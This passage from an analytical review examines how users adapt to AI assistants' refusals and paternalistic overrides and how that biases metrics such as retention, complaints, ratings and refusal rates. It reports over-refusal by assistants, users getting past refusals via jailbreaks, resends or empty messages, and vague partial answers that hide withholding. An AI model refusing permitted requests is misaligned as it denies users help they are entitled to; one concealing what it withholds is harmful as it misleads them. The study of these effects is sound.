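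Chance only partly determines which prompts are refused. In all nine WildChat cells in the table, a prompt's content predicts refusal well, with scores between 0.88 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the text and the moderation score capture whatever influences both the refusal and the user's next move. Kireyev also compared matched pairs of similar prompts and calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the results of that comparison. In six of the 13 cells, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal.

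A user may also abandon a conversation to try again in a new one. In the three largest risky cells, about four-fifths of the matched pairs consisted of near-identical prompts sent from the same internet address. One person asked GPT‑4 Turbo the same question about a Second World War game twice in a month, abandoned the conversation in which it refused, and continued the one in which it answered. Kireyev's measure counts the refused conversation as a loss, even if the user went straight from it to the other. Story writers often resend refused prompts in new conversations, so some of the measured loss probably comes from users who didn't leave.

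GPT‑4o's refusals reduced re-engagement by 7.6 points in WildChat's general traffic and by 2.9 points in a larger sample made up entirely of risky prompts. The first estimate uses only the general-traffic prompts that passed the moderation threshold. The model, the website and most of the months were the same, so Kireyev concludes that how much a refusal reduces re-engagement depends partly on who receives it. Perhaps people who didn't expect a refusal give up more easily than people who are testing the limits. But the two intervals overlap, and if we treat the samples as independent, the difference between the estimates falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

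### What people do when they continue

GPT‑3.5 Turbo is the exception, because its users seem to have been more likely to continue after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this positive estimate to persistent users. A language model classified the messages users sent after a refusal, and in this cell 78% of the non-empty ones repeated the request or escalated it, for instance with a jailbreak. But the figure for all 13 cells together is also 78%, so it doesn't by itself show that persistence explains the estimate.

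Two other results support the explanation better. In the GPT‑3.5 Turbo cell, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other cell. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what it had just refused to write. When Kireyev matched prompts only across different users, the estimate fell to +1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3. Much of the apparent gain therefore seems to come from users who kept trying.

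So re-engagement is a poor sign that a user has accepted an override. Across the 13 cells, only about one in ten non-empty messages after a refusal opened a new topic, while 8% were complaints, compared with 1% after an answer. A developer who tracked only retention would count the person sending empty messages as retained and the man who phoned his sister as lost.

The users who remain may also change over time. The loss after a refusal shrank across three successive versions of GPT‑4, from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8. The newer versions may have refused in a less off-putting way, or the people who minded refusals most may have stopped using WildChat by then, leaving a more tolerant group. The intervals overlap, so the decline could also be due to chance.

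### Policies and departures that the method misses

The method can't measure a model that refuses too consistently. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky pool, and for nearly half the pool the predicted chance of a refusal was above 90%. That left few answered conversations to compare with the refused ones. The estimate was a loss of 24.5 points, but the interval ran from 12.9 to 36.1, and Kireyev excluded the cell. If a developer's rule overrode every message about a subject, there would be no answered conversations on that subject to compare.

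Partial answers are also a problem because it's unclear whether they count as refusals. When Kireyev used a second classifier, 82% of the refusals the main method had recorded for GPT‑4o-mini on general traffic no longer counted as refusals, probably because that model tended to decline part of a request and help with the rest. Most of the larger estimates held up with the second classifier, but the loss for Vicuna-13b shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

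Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, GPT‑4.1-mini, is from April 2025. Both websites attracted enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev advises against applying the figures to consumer products. These figures, like the retry rates from WildChat, may not apply to paternalistic overrides.

Most importantly, the study covers only the next message, so it can't show whether a user later stopped using the service for some purpose or left it entirely. On that question, Kireyev cites Li and colleagues (2020), who studied a banking chatbot and found that about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. This suggests that a few bad experiences may be enough to lose someone, but it's hard to say how much the failures contributed without knowing how many the remaining customers had experienced.

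### Users who stay but stop taking advice

A user can also keep an assistant but pay less attention to it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to later advice from an AI that sometimes withholds it. They registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules beforehand, recruited 600 people online and analysed data from 455.

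Each participant made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. They picked an option, saw a message from the AI and could then change their choice. The AI gave 213 people advice every time. The other 242 read that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of decisions three to six they saw only "No advice available." Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

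The effect of selective advice depended on how participants rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, acceptance was higher with selective advice (53.3%) than with constant advice (38.2%). Among the other 340, it was lower with selective advice (68.1%) than with constant advice (73.4%). The effects on the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.016), although the decrease among the less confident group was not significant by itself.

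The two changes almost exactly cancel out when weighted by group size. A developer who compared the average user under each policy would have concluded that withholding advice made no difference, and Wolczynski and colleagues warn that ordinary product tests can hide such effects. Knowing users' actual skill wouldn't have helped either, because their response depended on how skilled they thought they were, not on how accurate their first answers were.

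Selective advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. On decisions where these participants had first chosen badly, the selective group accepted 61% of the AI's recommendations before it began withholding advice and 67% afterwards. Over the same periods, acceptance in the constant group fell from 57% to 41%. This comparison is based on only 182 answers, and the constant group's decline was marginally significant.

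Wolczynski and colleagues think that constantly weighing advice tires people who trust their own judgement. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI advised selectively, but in the researchers' analysis this explains only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance. Another explanation is that the AI irritated the group that received constant advice, because on two decisions it recommended a different option even to people who had already chosen well. However, the researchers found that experts in that group who had met more disagreement weren't less likely to accept advice later.

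The researchers also excluded 145 people from the experiment, including those who had misunderstood their group's instructions. Because the instructions differed, this could have removed different kinds of people from each group. The remaining groups were similar in self-rated skill, initial confidence and early accuracy, so a serious distortion seems unlikely.

The AI in this study withheld advice at random rather than for the user's good, though participants believed it had a reason for being selective. They were also paid for a session of about 15 minutes, so they had little reason to leave.

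If overrides had a similar effect, though, the users who rely most on the assistant's guidance would be the ones who became less receptive to it. A paternalistic policy may well be meant for those users. In the experiment, the participants who became less receptive still accepted more advice afterward than the self-rated experts did.

### Use that moves elsewhere

People who stop using a service for one purpose may use another service for it instead. One woman whom Tang and colleagues interviewed did this when she moved to Gemini. Kireyev's data can't show such moves, but researchers who studied age-verification laws in the United States could follow people across several websites.

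Since January 2023, Louisiana and more than 20 other states have required websites with a lot of pornography to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest such site, verified ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from most of the other states. XVideos, its main competitor, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws. The laws are meant to protect minors, but Pornhub's block also applied to adults, much like an assistant's blanket refusal to discuss a subject.

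Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to estimate the laws' effect on searches. To estimate what people in each state would have searched for without the law, they built a "synthetic control" from other states' data. In its simplest form, which they used for Louisiana, this is a mix of states weighted to closely follow Louisiana's searches before the law. If the two diverge afterwards, the gap is the estimated effect. The main analysis, which they registered in advance, uses a more flexible version of this method and covers all the states with enough data.

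Over the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than they would otherwise have been, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%, and searches for "porn" by 4.3%. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), the journal version of the study, reports the same changes for the two sites and for VPNs. When the researchers reran the analysis in thousands of other reasonable ways, the changes went in the same direction at least 98% of the time for both sites and 81% of the time for VPNs.

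Someone who looked only at Pornhub's figures would overestimate how much the laws reduced demand. Before the laws, there were about 300 searches for Pornhub for every 100 for XVideos. On that scale, Pornhub lost about 153 searches and XVideos gained about 48, so the net fall was about 105, or roughly two-thirds of the fall at Pornhub. These figures cover only two sites, which together have about 40% of the market.

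The Louisiana results suggest that people may leave even when they can get past a restriction. Adults there could still use Pornhub if they proved their age, yet searches for it fell 36.5 points on Google's 0-to-100 scale. That was about as much as the 33.8-point fall across all the states studied, most of which Pornhub blocked completely. Louisiana is only one state, but its results are a reason to doubt that every adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor will send in a selfie.

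Google works out where people are from their internet addresses, so if someone in Texas uses a VPN to visit Pornhub, the search data may place them in another state or abroad, making it look as if they have stopped visiting. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids this problem by using browsing records from about 550,000 people who let a research company track their devices. The company knows where each device is based, whether or not its owner uses a VPN.

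Brown and colleagues estimate that about 50 of every 100 hours people spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, about 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws, and only 10 ended. If they had been unable to see VPN use, 40 of the 50 restricted hours would have seemed to end. That probably explains much of the difference from the two-thirds that Lang and colleagues estimated.

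A site that sorted its visitors by apparent location would make the same mistake. It would conclude that people in the affected states had left, although most of their hours on restricted sites continued through a VPN. An AI developer could be similarly misled if users opened a second account, or used the assistant without signing in, to ask about things the policy overrides on their main account.

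The shares themselves may not carry over to AI assistants. Brown and colleagues can't see private browsing, which many people use for pornography, and 87% of the devices in their sample are desktop computers. Users may also find it easier to switch pornography sites than to replace an assistant that has stored months of their conversations.

Neither study shows whether the laws reached the people they were meant for. Google's data doesn't include ages, and the browsing panel includes only adults. Brown and colleagues suggest that users aged 18 to 24 may give some idea of how teenagers respond, but this still doesn't show whether any of the 10 hours that ended would have been a child's.

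## How does adaptation bias the numbers that monitoring shows?

Every average that a developer monitors depends on who uses the assistant, what they ask about and what happens when they ask. If $g$ stands for a group of users and $k$ for a type of request, the average is

$$M = \sum_g w_g \sum_k p_{gk}\, y_{gk}$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of all requests, $p_{gk}$ is the share of its requests that are of type $k$, and $y_{gk}$ is the average outcome of those type-$k$ requests, such as the fraction that lead to a complaint. The earlier formula for the complaint rate is a simpler version of this one that treats all users as one group.

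Suppose people with a chronic illness send 10% of all requests, half of their requests are about medication, and they complain about 20% of the replies to those. If nobody complains about anything else, the complaint rate is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1%. The rate could fall to 0.5% if so many of these people left that the group sent only 5% of requests, if they stayed but asked about medication half as often, or if the replies improved and they complained about only 10% of them. The chart of complaints would look the same in each case, but the assistant would have become better at answering a given question only in the last.

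Even $y_{gk}$ can mislead if the groups are too broad. If the angriest chronically ill users leave first, those who remain will complain about a smaller share of replies, even though the replies haven't changed.

To judge the policy, the developer needs a different average:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Y_{1i} - Y_{0i}\right)$$

This is the average effect on all $N$ people exposed to the policy, including those who later left or dropped the subject. It weights everyone equally, whereas $M$ gives the most weight to whoever sends the most messages.

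### How a harmful policy can look good

Suppose a policy overrides 1,000 users who ask about a sensitive topic. It helps 600 of them by one unit each and harms 400 by two units each, so its average effect is (600 − 800) / 1,000 = −0.2 units per user. When the developer asks these users whether they approve of the override, 70% of those it helps and 10% of those it harms say yes, which is 420 + 40 = 460 people, or 46%.

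Over the following months, 200 of the harmed users leave, and another 100 stay but avoid the topic. The policy now overrides 600 people it helps and 100 it harms. If the remaining 100 approve at the same rate as before, approval is 430 out of 700, or 61%. The average effect on these 700 is (600 − 200) / 700 = +0.57. The policy seems to have become popular and useful, although nobody has changed their mind and the assistant still gives the same replies.

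The departures reduced $w_g$ for the harmed group, and the avoidance reduced $p_{gk}$. The previous section's attrition formula gives the size of the error if it counts avoiders as leavers: 0.3 × (0.57 + 2) = 0.77, which is the gap between +0.57 and −0.2. Approval could rise further, since the few harmed users who approve have less reason to leave. If all 300 who left or avoided the topic had disapproved, approval would be 66%.

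The example assumes that leavers and avoiders still lose two units each, but the actual loss may be smaller or larger. A woman who gets equally good answers from another company's assistant loses little beyond the trouble of switching. Another who gives up an assistant that also helped her at work may lose more than two units. If the 300 lost nothing, the average effect over all 1,000 people would be +0.4, and the developer would be right to think the policy beneficial. The policy is harmful overall only if the 300 lose more than 1.33 units each on average. The developer's logs contain nothing about how the 200 who left are faring, and only messages on other subjects from the 100 who stayed.

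### How a good policy can look bad

Suppose another policy helps 800 users by one unit each and harms 200 by two units each, for an average effect of +0.4. Of the users it helps, 600 learn to ask differently and no longer trigger it. For example, a man who asked for a diagnosis and got a list of questions for his doctor might ask for the list next time.

That leaves 200 people the policy helps and 200 it harms, with an average effect of −0.5. With the same approval rates as in the first example, approval falls from 58% to 40%. A developer who looked only at overridden users might withdraw a policy that was working.

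This assumes that the 600 keep the benefit after they change how they ask. If they instead found wordings that got them the diagnosis, they might lose the benefit, and the average effect over all 1,000 people would then be −0.2. The policy is beneficial overall only if the 600 keep more than a third of the benefit on average. The number of overrides falls by the same amount whether they keep the benefit or lose it.

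In both examples, approval and measured benefit move together because the people whom the policy helps are more likely to approve of it. They can also move in opposite directions. In the first example, 180 of the people whom the policy helps disapprove of it. If only those 180 left, approval would rise from 46% to 56%, while the average effect on those remaining would fall from −0.2 to −0.46.

### Which way adaptation pushes each metric

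Most of the common metrics can move in either direction, depending on how users adapt.

| Metric | Adaptations that raise it | Adaptations that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Resending refused requests; overstating distress to reach a more careful model | Avoiding the topic; wording requests to avoid an override; leaving |
| Complaints | Complaining more because complaints seem to work | Leaving; giving up on complaining |
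| Average rating of overrides | Departure or avoidance by people who dislike overrides; getting used to refusals | Rewording by people who were content with the override |
| Appeals | Appealing more as word spreads that appeals succeed | Retrying, leaving or putting up with the override instead |
| Recorded incidents | Telling the assistant more because it seems trustworthy | Hiding a problem; taking it to another service |
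| Retention | Staying to retry; earlier departure of those most inclined to leave | Leaving; needing the assistant less because its advice worked |

The override rate can change greatly while the model stays the same. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes tests on 38 topics, with three user personas for each. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations when the user asked directly, but every model tested refused in 1% or less when the user argued about the topic instead. If real users learned to argue instead of asking, a developer could see refusals almost disappear.

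The measured refusal rate also depends on whether a developer counts conversations or topics. Llama 4 Maverick refused all three personas on only three of the 38 topics, or 7.9%, which is about a quarter of its refusal rate per conversation.

Refusal rates in real traffic are similarly unstable. In the largest groups of conversations that Kireyev studied, the overall refusal rate tripled during the collection period, even though each group came from a single model version at nearly constant settings. The most likely explanation is that people were sending different requests. They may have been adapting to refusals, or the site's users may have changed.

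Resending refused messages raises the override rate without increasing the number of people affected. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages, each from a different person, get a refusal. If half of those people resend the message once and get another refusal, the rate rises from 5% to 7.3%, but the assistant has still refused only 50 people. Counting people instead of messages solves this only if the developer can recognise the same person across accounts.

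A fall in complaints is weak evidence that users are content, because complaining takes effort and people do it partly to get results. OpenAI changed its safety routing soon after subscribers protested, which may have taught some of them that protest works. Users who see no response may stop complaining. If complaints work like the reactions in the music experiment, a developer could change how many it receives just by telling users what it does with them.

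An appeal is a formal request to reverse an override, as when an adult sends a selfie to show that ChatGPT has mistaken them for a minor. Suppose ChatGPT makes this mistake with 1,000 adults, 100 of them appeal, and 95 succeed. The developer then has a record of 95 mistakes, and its data still lists the other 905 adults as minors. If it retrained the system as though every unchallenged decision were correct, it would teach the system to repeat the mistakes that nobody appealed. A fall in appeals could mean that the predictions have improved or that more adults would rather accept the restrictions than send a selfie.

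Incident counts measure actual harm, but only the harm the developer finds out about. Suppose there would be 100 serious cases a month without a policy, all visible to the developer. The policy prevents 20, and half of the people in the other 80 take their problems elsewhere. The developer counts 40 cases, a fall of 60%, when the real fall is 20%. If the policy prevented nothing and half the people still went elsewhere, the count would fall by 50%.

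Monitoring can also make a policy look worse than it is. If a gentler policy leads people to talk about suicidal thoughts they had previously hidden, the developer will record more sensitive conversations, even though the policy may be working as it should. But if the same detector both triggers overrides and counts incidents, any case worded in a way that doesn't trigger the override will also go uncounted.

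Retention tends to improve by itself as a policy gets older. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users dislike a policy so much that half of those remaining leave each month, while 2% of the other users do. The developer keeps 88% of its users in the first month, 93% in the second and 95% in the third. Retention rises because most of the people who disliked the policy have left, though a chart of these figures might suggest that users are getting used to it.

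How a refusal is written also affects retention. For one version of GPT‑4 Turbo, Kireyev estimates that a terse refusal made users 16.6 percentage points less likely to send another message, compared with 9.6 points for a long one. The model may give long refusals to different kinds of requests than terse ones, so length may not explain the whole difference. But if length explains much of it, a developer could improve its retention figures by writing longer refusals while overriding the same requests.

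### What ratings reward

Ratings are the most direct measure of what users think of an override, but a poor guide to whether it was justified. The clearest evidence of how much people dislike refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' replies to their prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted all the replies with about 88% accuracy. It distinguished ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, which cite a lack of information or ability. Because ties are common, even an ordinary reply wins only about a third of the time.

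| Type of reply | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against an ordinary reply. Some of this penalty could arise because models that refuse more also write worse replies, but the penalty remained when Pasch controlled for the models and for the length and relevance of the replies.

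These figures depend on which requests users send. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 30% of the prompts that received an ethical refusal. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, which included harmless jokes and questions about cheating in video games. If people stopped sending the unflagged prompts, the overall win rate of refusals would rise from 8% to 11%, and a developer might conclude that its refusals had improved when they had not.

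Arena's visitors chose to take part and may not resemble ordinary users. Unlike most chatbot users, they also see an alternative beside each refusal, which may make the refusal look worse. Pasch left out conversations with more than one exchange, partly to avoid complications such as jailbreak attempts, so the win rates are weak evidence about people who have had time to adapt within a conversation. Pasch also reports no separate figure for prompts about self-harm, where an ethical refusal is most likely to be paternalistic.

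In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings distinguish justified refusals from mistaken ones. They had 480 people in the United States evaluate 3,840 pairs of prompts and replies. Each participant read eight prompts, with a motive to imagine for each. A request for classic jokes, for example, could come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to offend people. The participant then rated a prepared reply to each prompt on several seven-point scales.

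The replies took one of five forms: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection, a vague partial answer or a full answer. The form affected the ratings far more than the motive, which had almost no effect overall. People preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Among the other forms, they liked the partial answer best, and it reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

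So a developer could make its policy much more accurate, overriding only people with harmful aims, and see little change in its ratings. If it replaced flat refusals with vague answers, its ratings could rise considerably even if it still wrongly overrode the same people. The partial answers in this study were deliberately incomplete and didn't say that the model was declining anything. They may have had an advantage partly because people didn't realise how much the assistant had withheld, though the study doesn't establish this.

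The participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether they stayed in character. Someone pretending to have a motive may care less about it than someone who has it. The motive also made some difference, since participants playing malicious users reacted more negatively to refusals than those playing harmless ones.

The ratings depended most on how well the reply matched what the participant expected, so adaptation can distort them in another way. People who come to expect refusals on a subject may rate the same refusal higher in June than they did in January, so $y_{gk}$ would rise even though the policy was doing no more good. Zheng and colleagues also found that the reply people received influenced their view of what the model should have done. But each participant saw only single exchanges, so the study doesn't show whether ratings rise over weeks of use.

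*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated refusals, but only within one session. The researchers showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers. Participants saw zero, two or four refusals, with or without a brief explanation. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were false.

On a scale from 1 to 5, unexplained refusals scored 1.23 when there were two and 1.24 when there were four, so people seem not to have got used to them or become more irritated. An explanation raised the score to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but only to 1.41 when they were frequent, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. A developer who tests an explanation on people who seldom meet an override may therefore overestimate how well people who meet them often will receive it.

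People were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Average satisfaction was 3.38 for the system that never refused and 3.21 for the one that refused twice and explained why, a difference that was only just statistically significant. A developer who chose between them by average rating would pick the system that never refused, even though it gave nine false answers and the other gave eight.

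The participants didn't have to act on what they read, so a false answer did them no harm. The system also refused because it lacked reliable information, which isn't a paternalistic reason. But one result suggests how attrition could affect a cautious system's ratings. People with a strong desire for definite answers rated refusing systems lower overall and were worse at telling true answers from false ones. If they left, ratings would rise, but the system would have lost some of the people who most needed its caution.

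### Why data from one policy may not predict the next

A developer that knows about these biases might still use its logs to predict the effect of a policy change, by replaying last month's requests and counting how many the new rule would override. This works only if people would have sent the same requests under the new rule.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, examined this assumption with a mathematical model, which the music experiment later adapted. In their model, a platform considers a limited set of possible descriptions of a user, $\hat{q}_1, \hat{q}_2, \ldots$, and gives each a probability $\mu_t(\hat{q}_i)$ at step $t$. It recommends an item $Z_t$, sees the user's response $B_t$ and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

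$$\mu_{t+1}(\hat{q}_i) = \frac{\mu_t(\hat{q}_i)\,\hat{q}_i(B_t \mid Z_t)}{\sum_j \mu_t(\hat{q}_j)\,\hat{q}_j(B_t \mid Z_t)}$$

After a user responds, the platform treats descriptions of her that fit the response as more probable and chooses its next recommendation accordingly. Naive users consider only the current item. A strategic user chooses her behaviour based on what the platform will eventually infer about her from it, taking into account the effort of acting against her immediate wishes.

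The researchers illustrate this with a film service that classifies people as watching only horror, only comedy or both. One user likes many horror films and a few comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classifies her as watching both and fills half her feed with comedies, most of which she dislikes. She therefore ignores even the comedies she would enjoy, and the service shows her horror. She gets better films and the service gets more clicks, so strategization helps both as long as the algorithm stays the same.

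A service might consider showing less of the content it classes as toxic, including horror films. Based on its data, the service expects that this user will never click on comedies, so it predicts that she will click less if it shows her fewer horror films. But she might start clicking on comedies once horror films are harder to find. Cen and colleagues prove that a service can predict that a new algorithm will lower its payoff when it would actually raise it, even though the service correctly predicts its payoff under the current algorithm. A developer who tests the service's predictions against current data would therefore get no warning of the error.

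Nor does it help to make only small changes. In a more general version of the model, the researchers take any current algorithm that gives every item some chance of appearing. They show that there is a new algorithm $p'$, as close to the current one as one likes, and a user with certain preferences for whom the error in the predicted payoff is at least

$$\sqrt{\zeta(p')^2 - 4(\beta - \alpha)} - \varepsilon$$

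Here $\zeta(p')$ is the largest difference in predicted payoff between any two descriptions of a user under the new algorithm, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lower and upper limits on the variance of the platform's payoff, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. If the variance is nearly constant, the error is about as large as it can be. This happens because a strategic user may be almost indifferent between two ways of behaving, so a tiny change in the algorithm can switch her from one to the other. The result holds even when the platform can describe users almost perfectly.

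This proves that such cases exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. Cen and colleagues choose both the new algorithm and the user's preferences to produce the error. They also assume that users know exactly how the platform works, that the platform learns by Bayes' rule, that preferences don't change, and that everyone uses the platform long enough for its beliefs to settle. They say that imperfect knowledge would only make the problem worse, though they leave that case to later work. But users who understand very little might not adapt enough to cause large errors.

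The problem largely disappears when users are naive. The prediction error has an upper limit that shrinks as the platform's descriptions of users become finer, provided that the algorithm treats similar users similarly. But every user in the model stays with the platform, so the result doesn't apply to users who leave. A person who leaves after a refusal because leaving is simplest isn't being strategic, but her departure still changes the data.

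Unlike with a film service, the user of an assistant usually speaks first, but a similar error could arise. Suppose people have learned not to mention alcohol because the assistant responds by telling them to see a doctor. A developer considering removing that override finds few messages about alcohol in its logs and predicts that the change will hardly matter. Once people hear about the change, many might start asking about alcohol again. The developer would then have underestimated both the good the change could do and the number of risky conversations it would bring.

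A detector that makes finer distinctions can also backfire. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform's payoff can fall when it adds a new description of users to its set, even though the addition could never lower the payoff if users kept behaving as before. The new description can stop a user from being misread in the way she wanted, so she moves still further from her natural behaviour. An assistant's developer, for example, might train a detector to recognise personal questions disguised as fiction. A user who had relied on that disguise might then choose one that gave the developer even less information about her.

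Cen and colleagues recommend making algorithms trustworthy, meaning that a user gains nothing by strategizing and does at least reasonably well when she behaves naively. The second condition is needed because a platform that recommended only videos everyone hated would give nobody a reason to strategize. They suggest letting users choose between several algorithms and giving them ways to provide useful feedback.

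A paternalistic override policy can easily fail the first condition because it withholds something the user wants. Even if the developer is right about what is good for her, she has a reason to reword her request whenever that might get her what she wants. Letting her switch the policy off would remove that reason, and her requests would probably become more honest. But the developer would then learn about the policy mainly from people who had chosen to keep it.

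## Why can a staged rollout mislead even when users are assigned at random?

Random assignment stops users from choosing whether an override policy applies to them, so a comparison with a random holdout group is fair at the start. If the developer can measure how everyone in both groups fares, including those who later leave, the difference between the averages is a fair estimate of the policy's effect on these people over the period measured.

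A staged rollout is meant to show how users would fare in the long run if the policy applied to everyone, but it can mislead even when users are assigned at random. A stage may end before users have learned how the policy works. The policy may also affect the holdout group, or work differently once everyone is on it. And users who went through one stage bring what they learned into the next.

### Stages that end too early

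*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses experiments at Microsoft to describe two ways people's response to a new feature changes over time. A novelty effect is strong at first and fades as people get used to the feature. A primacy effect grows as people adopt it. An override policy could produce either effect. Users might complain a lot in the first week and then stop, or barely notice the policy until they have met it several times.

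In one experiment, Microsoft changed a button on the msn.com home page so that it opened the Mail app instead of the Outlook.com website. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. A developer who looked only at total clicks would have called the change a success, but the increase on the changed button shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before, and perhaps tried its neighbour to see whether that still worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment midway to avoid annoying people.

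To detect this kind of learning, the researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over time. If $T_1$ and $T_t$ are the averages for people with the new feature in the first period and in period $t$, and $C_1$ and $C_t$ are the averages for people without it, the estimated effect of learning is

$$\hat{\delta}_t = (T_t - T_1) - (C_t - C_1)$$

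Suppose users under an override policy make 12 complaints per 1,000 in the first week and 7 in the fourth, while the holdout group makes 4 and then 5. The policy's initial effect is 12 − 4 = 8 extra complaints per 1,000. The effect of learning is (7 − 12) − (5 − 4) = −6, so by the fourth week the policy adds only 2. Subtracting the change in the holdout group removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday. If the effect is still changing when the stage ends, the developer can fit a curve to the estimates and extrapolate.

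In the msn.com experiment, this method confirmed that the effect on total clicks was fading (p = 0.0083). In another experiment, with about 300,000 users in each group, a Microsoft application opened with a special page about its new features the first time people used it after an update. Views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the first three days. By the third week the difference was 1.23%, which could have been due to chance. The method can show that an effect is changing, but not why. It detected the change in the first week, but the special page appeared only once, so the effect may have faded because the treatment was over.

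The method also doesn't solve attrition. When someone has no data for a period, the analyst can either record a zero or leave that person out. If the measure is complaints, a zero makes a user who left in anger look content. Leaving people out assumes that they go missing for the same reasons in both groups, which is false if overrides drive some of them away.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, show how this could lead to a wrong decision. They used two weeks of click data from 41,768 users to simulate a streaming service that adds advertisements between videos. The simulated users click on the advertisements at first and later ignore them, and some leave the service. An ordinary analysis of the first week gave an average gain of 0.32 in clicks. The long-run effect on users who were still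 active was almost zero (0.02), but the total effect over users' remaining time with the service was −0.70, because fewer of them stayed. The researchers built these departures into the simulation, so the result shows that the mistake is possible, but not how common it is.

Real experiments are often short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Typical experiments last between three days and three months. On social media, a change in how content is ranked can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week stage would show about 29% of it.

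Occasionally the early result points in the wrong direction. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. Sigerson and colleagues report that viewers were spending 0.5% less time watching after three weeks, but were watching more than the holdout group after three months. Facebook did roughly the opposite, removing some of its quality rules for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube's change resembles an override because it made videos that people wanted to watch harder to find, and a three-week stage would have counted against it. However, watch time doesn't show whether anyone was better off.

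### Automatic enrolment in retirement saving

Automatic enrolment in retirement plans is a paternalistic policy old enough for researchers to compare its early results with later ones. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary, and the employer often adds a matching amount. Employees used to have to sign up, but under automatic enrolment they contribute unless they opt out. Like an override, this steers people towards something that is supposed to be good for them, though it isn't strictly an override because it replaces inaction rather than a request.

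Early studies found that automatic enrolment greatly increased the share of employees who saved. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the extra saving lasts. It compared 62,430 employees hired at nine firms in the year after an automatic policy began with 55,937 hired in the year before. Four firms introduced automatic enrolment. Two already had it and added automatic escalation, which raises contributions each year unless the employee objects. Three introduced both at once.

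The researchers calculated the effect several times, accounting for one more complication each time. The table shows the increase in yearly saving as a percentage of income.

| What the estimate includes | Enrolment | Escalation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the first year of employment | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Behaviour over five years | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
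| Withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

For automatic enrolment alone, the first-year estimate is about three and a half times the final one. Following people for longer accounts for 0.36 of the 1.58-point drop. At two of the four firms, employees hired under the old rules gradually caught up with those enrolled automatically by raising their contributions faster. The comparison group's behaviour therefore changed over time, and the behaviour of a holdout group of chatbot users might too.

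Most of the rest comes from job changes. At each firm, between 43% and 90% of employees left within five years. Many left before they were fully entitled to their employer's contributions, which accounts for another 0.36 points. The remaining 0.86 points come from withdrawals, and people made nearly all of these when they left. On average they took 42% of their balance in cash. Firms could pay out balances under $1,000 without asking, and employees under the automatic policies were more likely to leave with small balances.

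Most earlier studies measured the effect at a given time only among people still at the firm, which is like judging an override policy by the users who remain. In a larger sample of 21 plans, the share of employees who accepted escalation fell from 43% at the first increase to 36% at the second and 29% at the third. One of the early studies had reported 85% acceptance, but it mostly counted who had opted out before the first increase was due.

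The firms didn't assign employees at random, so people hired before and after the change may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The final figures assume that people repeat the same behaviour in every later job. Nobody measured whether employees were better off, and someone who spends her savings while out of work may be making a sensible choice.

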